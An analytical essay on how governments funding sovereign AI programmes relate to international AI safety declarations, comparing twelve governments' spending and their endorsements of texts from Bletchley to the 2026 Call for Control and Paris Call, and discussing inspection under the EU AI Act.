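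The new programme could still reduce the overall danger if it made the others more careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two frontier programmes each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 9.75 per cent. Adding a third, very careful programme with a 1 per cent chance would raise the total to about 10.7 per cent. To bring it back to 9.75 per cent, the new programme would have to reduce the risk from each of the others to about 4.5 per cent. A joint programme's own good behaviour is therefore not enough to offset the risk it adds.

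Abecassis and colleagues argue that many researchers dislike the secrecy of the leading companies, and that a responsible public project could push its rivals to improve by recruiting them. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that includes people who left home long ago and may not want to return. Leicht expects the project to pay senior researchers tens of millions of dollars each over its life, which suggests that the mission alone would not be enough to attract them.

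The rules inside a joint programme could be better than those of a private company. Under the CERN for AI plan, independent experts would audit the programme's safety framework, and member countries would have to approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. A supermajority rule is useful here because a divided board could not release a dangerous model. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose deciding in advance which new capabilities would trigger tighter oversight. But the members would appoint the auditing boards, so a rival government would have little reason to rely on those boards instead of its own inspectors.

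Leicht's project would have less need to win consumers, and so less reason to release addictive products. But it would be under great pressure to catch up. It would recruit from American laboratories partly to learn their methods, which Leicht calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", and its funders would expect a frontier model within about two years. It would also use up the coalition's influence over the chip supply to protect its own purchases, influence that governments might otherwise have used to seek a safety agreement.

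Shared research into how models work and how to make them reliable has the clearest safety benefit of any part of these plans. It is one of the four areas of work proposed for CERN for AI, and governments could fund it without building another frontier model. But they would still be using the same foreign systems, so a minister who had promised voters independence would find it hard to fund only the research.

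## Which governments build their own AI and which join safety arrangements

Most governments that want their own AI still build it at home. If that choice made them less willing to accept safety arrangements, the biggest spenders on national AI would tend not to endorse international texts on AI risk. Comparing twelve governments, including the two whose companies lead the field, provides a rough test.

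### Twelve national programmes

| Government | Main public money | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Private firms build the models; Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each for four developers (2025) | Technological dominance |
| China | State AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (2025) | Self-reliance |
| European Union | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories, about half of it from the EU | Technological sovereignty |
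| Britain | £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware | Making AI as well as buying it; leverage over suppliers |
| France | An extra €655 million (June 2026) | Not depending on partners' goodwill |
| Germany | About half the cost of the €500 million JUPITER supercomputer | European digital sovereignty |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing and up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere | Not leaving AI's future for others to decide |
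| India | About 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | Technological sovereignty; AI suited to India |
| Japan | 10 trillion yen for AI and chips up to fiscal 2030 | Growth and economic security |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget | Becoming one of the top three AI powers |
| Singapore | S$70 million for language models | South-East Asian languages and cultures |
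| United Arab Emirates | $300 million for its open Falcon models | An economy less dependent on oil |

The amounts are not comparable, because Japan's figure includes support for chip makers, South Korea's covers a single year, and France's is one announcement among many. But they give a sense of scale. Singapore's programme costs about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of what Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026. The budget for India's five-year mission would pay for about one such run.

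Governments also support domestic AI in ways that don't show up in programme budgets. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would steer public contracts towards providers under European control, which could be worth more to a company like Mistral than a grant.

Some governments build their own AI mainly for reasons other than independence. Singapore wants models that work in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and the UAE wants an industry that will outlast its oil. The United States does not depend on a foreign supplier of frontier models, so it has no such reliance to reduce. The other eleven governments fund AI partly to rely less on foreign AI. These eleven include the EU and two of its members, France and Germany.

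### From Bletchley to New Delhi

All twelve governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at the first global summit on AI safety. According to the UK government, they agreed that frontier AI could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or problems of control. The declaration committed them to further discussion and research.

Six months later in Seoul, a smaller group agreed to form a network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The UK government said members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor harms and incidents. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members take on some continuing work, but each government still decides what to share.

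The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a broader statement on open, inclusive and trustworthy AI. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reports 61 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign. In his speech at the summit, US Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that the British government said little that day, but a spokesperson soon complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

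A year later, both of them backed the New Delhi summit's declaration. It imposed no obligations on governments. It promoted access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation on trustworthy systems, and it endorsed respect for national sovereignty.

### What the Call for Control asks

The Call for Control of 21 September 2026 is more relevant to this debate because it mentions verification. The text published by the President of Finland asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. But it only asks UN members to "explore creating" a UN institution, whose tasks would include convening states when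 AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, which can't make testing mandatory for their competitors. Only governments could do that, and they promised no laws. The new institution is the strongest item on the list, but the wording used for it is the weakest.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. President Alexander Stubb of Finland would have liked a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that he left the institution's form open to avoid some people's reservations about the United Nations. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown. They hoped the United States and China would eventually join.

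If drafters remove whatever a government might refuse, a long list of names is evidence of good drafting, but much weaker evidence of how much the signatories would agree to. The drafting also suggests that Stubb expected concerns about outside authority to keep some governments away.

Reports disagree about who has signed. The launch list had 22 names from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. France was not on the list. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), published a few days later, still said that France had not signed, as did Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

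France joined on 23 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), which cites an updated Norwegian government list of 26 countries and von der Leyen. The other reports were probably based on the launch list. Perspektif also notes that von der Leyen's signature does not mean that every EU country supports the Call. Italy and Poland, for example, were still missing on 25 September. Britain, the United States and China were also missing.

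### Counting the signatures

| Government | Founding member of the institute network | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Call for Control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two days after launch |
| Germany | Through the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
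| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | Not at launch |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at launch |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at launch |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Excluding the United States, seven of the eleven sovereign builders helped found the network in their own right. Ten signed in Paris, all eleven signed in New Delhi, and at least six signed the Call for Control. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* lists India, South Korea and Japan among the governments missing at the Call's launch, but any of them may have been among the handful that joined in the following days.

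Governments can fund a national AI programme and also sign declarations about AI safety. At least five of the eleven builders in the table (which leaves out the EU) signed the Call, or 45 per cent, compared with at most 21 of the other 182 members of the United Nations, or about 12 per cent.

Countries with large AI programmes were almost four times as likely to sign as the rest, probably because of wealth and personal contacts rather than caution learned from building AI. Richer countries have bigger programmes and more diplomats who work on technology. The organisers also started with people they knew. In reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recalls that Mark Carney of Canada answered his message within ten minutes to say that Canada would join. Many of the 182 probably never got such a message before the launch.

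The comparison still counts against the simple version of the worry, that a government loses interest in discussing shared rules once it starts paying for its own AI. The signatures don't rule out a more careful version, that governments building their own AI join only the arrangements that require them to give up nothing.

### Sovereignty as a reason to refuse

American officials use sovereignty as an argument against global institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the New Delhi summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He defined AI sovereignty for other countries as owning and using the best technology, much of which they would buy from the United States. The administration still endorsed the summit's declaration, which it apparently did not consider a form of global governance.

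At the United Nations in September 2026, the day after President Trump attacked "globalist" regulation, Kratsios said that AI's rapid advance was no reason to restrict it through new global governance structures, according to reporter.gr.

Washington was still open to some cooperation. The Straits Times reports that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September, the day before the Call's launch, and promised further talks on AI safety. The American position seems to be that the two leading powers may deal with each other directly, but that nobody else should have authority over either. A government can hold that view because it values independence, or because it is ahead and sees no reason to give smaller countries a vote, and the official statements are consistent with both reasons.

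### Sovereignty as a reason to join

Chinese officials talk about sovereignty at least as much, but they use it to recruit members for international AI arrangements. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products and that every country has an equal right to develop AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to spread the technology and coordinate rules.

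This offer is attractive to a government that fears an American cut-off like the one in June 2026, because it promises help with building AI and a say in the rules, with no interference in return. But an organisation whose members join because it promises not to interfere would have trouble sending inspectors to their data centres, particularly Chinese ones.

Membership is also a poor measure of willingness to accept safety rules, because it has become a test of loyalty. The draft American letter on "duplicative initiatives" would have made countries choose between such organisations and Pax Silica, the American supply-chain alliance. A country that stayed out of China's organisation might be protecting its chip supply, and one that joined might mainly want cheap models and data centres.

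The New Delhi declaration used the principle of respect for sovereignty in a similar but milder way. It reassured governments that they could sign without losing control, which presumably helped bring in both the United States and China. In the earlier worked example's terms, the drafters made r, the control that the rules take away, close to zero, so a state would sign however heavily it weighed control.

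The United Nations has gone furthest in including all governments. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. Every government building its own AI can attend because attendance carries no commitments.

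### Sovereignty beside safety work

British policy links building domestic AI with joining safety arrangements more closely than most governments' policies do. The £500 million for domestic AI companies is meant to give Britain leverage, and the AI Security Institute is in a way meant to do the same, because other governments want its results.

Britain and Norway agreed a statement on 12 November 2026 that covers both sovereign computing and shared safety work. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two ministers undertake to explore secure hosting for "national compute assets", joint development of military AI, and cooperation on testing between the British institute and its Norwegian counterpart. The statement suggests that the two governments consider these aims compatible, but it again commits them only to "explore", so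 it is not yet evidence that they have done anything.

Signatures to the Call for Control, which Norway and Finland wrote, are a poor measure of cooperation on AI safety because they would wrongly rank Bahrain and Kazakhstan above Britain. Bahrain and Kazakhstan signed at the launch, although neither has a frontier developer to inspect. Britain has not signed, but it has tested far more frontier models than almost any signatory.

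France addressed both AI safety and technological independence within weeks. On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting on AI risks. On 1 December, the eve of a meeting with eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, he wrote in posts that Europe must use its savings to secure its technological independence. He added that Europeans did not want to be mere consumers of other people's innovations, and that people would not adopt AI on a large scale without trust. enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reproduces the posts.

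The next day Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a plan to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory for "sovereign" AI research. As in the early years of the joint fighter, governments are citing sovereignty as a reason to build together.

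The list is also a small test of whether shared development and safety commitments go together. Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands had signed the Call for Control. Italy and Poland were not among its signatories in late September but agreed to share computing in December. Britain, by contrast, shares safety research widely but pays for its sovereign AI programme alone.

### Nearness to the frontier

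The simplest rival explanation for who signed the Call is that countries with frontier developers have something to lose by signing. The two countries that lead the field did not sign. Reporter.gr, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly consume AI and do not host the leading companies.

The sample is too small to support a conclusion. If six of twelve governments sign and six do not, two picked at random will both be non-signatories 23 per cent of the time (6/12 × 5/11), so the pattern could easily be chance. Nearness to the frontier also doesn't explain why Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, because none of them has a developer at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic.

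Being ahead in AI gives a government a reason to refuse safety arrangements, but whether it acts on that reason seems to depend on who governs. Under the Biden administration, the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and helped to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. It then refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in 2025. Its lead can't explain the change, because it was at least as far ahead under Biden. The arrival of a new president with a different view of regulation and international bodies explains it better.

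At the Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common standards for testing and a system for states to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Both companies had commercial reasons to want predictable rules, but they were then asking for more international control than the US government would accept.

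### Alliance with Washington

Alternatively, governments under American protection may avoid texts that Washington dislikes. Britain, Japan and South Korea, the three countries whose dependence on Washington worried Leicht, were all missing when the Call was launched.

Alliance with the United States may have influenced individual governments, but it predicts very little about which ones join safety arrangements. Of the six countries in the table that have defence treaties with the United States (Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea), three signed the Call and three did not, at least at first. In Paris in 2025, five of the six signed a statement that the United States had rejected. Australia, which depends heavily on American protection and is buying American submarines, signed the Call on the first day. India, which has no alliance with the United States, did not sign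 it.

The absent governments gave other reasons. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). ChannelNews suggests that some of the governments that held back may have wanted to launch their own text rather than sign someone else's. This fits France fairly well. It called the Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, joined the Call that same day, and had its own declaration seven weeks later.

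Wanting to lead on AI safety is a form of national pride, though a fairly harmless one for safety itself. It produces unnecessary declarations and may delay an agreement while governments compete to host it, but it does not make them reject its terms.

### How little the texts demand

France's declaration asks for more than the earlier ones. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out a common framework for evaluating frontier models and lists verification among the areas that need immediate results. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises the commitments. Developers would let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, report known risks publicly and have a way to shut a model down. Governments would create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border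 harm. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository.

The governments of Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the declaration. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere but not Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the American Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their governments did not sign.

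All eleven countries in the table endorsed the New Delhi declaration, at least five endorsed the Call for Control, and only two endorsed the Paris Call. Fewer governments signed as the texts became more specific, as one would expect if the long lists of signatories reflected how little signing committed governments to. The trend is suggestive at best. The Paris Call came out of a meeting of about fifty people and had been open for less than a month by early December. The Paris statement of 2025 also doesn't fit the trend, since two governments refused to sign it even though it required almost nothing of them.

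Japan's position hints at how sovereignty might limit a stronger agreement. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On those terms, a government can share methods while still making all its own decisions.

France and Canada, the two sovereign builders that signed, have the most to protect among the middle powers because they have Mistral and Cohere. Lobbying by subsidised companies did not stop either government from endorsing independent evaluation. But the commitment places little burden on the companies so far. Libnanews points out that the declaration has no implementation timetable or penalties, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the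 declaration for lacking enforcement power.

### Signing and accepting inspection

None of these texts would give foreign officials access to a data centre. A government that signs the Call for Control would still have to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and resolve disputes over what inspectors may see before admitting one. It could drop out at any of these points without contradicting its signature. Argentina and Brazil spent years on such steps even after they had decided to cooperate.

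The best evidence on inspection comes from the EU. Its AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, demand access to them, including their source code, and fine developers that refuse. Extra duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Act gives an outside authority power over companies that France and Germany regard as national assets.

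France, Germany and Italy accepted the EU AI Act reluctantly. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, they circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were then Europe's most promising developers, and Mistral lobbied hard against the rules. Macron warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. This is probably the clearest case of a wish for domestic AI making governments less willing to accept a safety rule. However, it is hard to rule out that they wanted economic growth and would have taken the same position without any talk of sovereignty.

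All three governments nevertheless voted for the AI Act in 2024, after negotiators had softened the rules. The Act was easier to accept because it binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe as well as European ones, the member states helped to write it, and it exempts military and national security uses. France had accepted European nuclear inspectors decades earlier on similar terms, which excluded its defence material from inspection. A sovereign AI programme run by a defence ministry would likewise be exempt from the Act.
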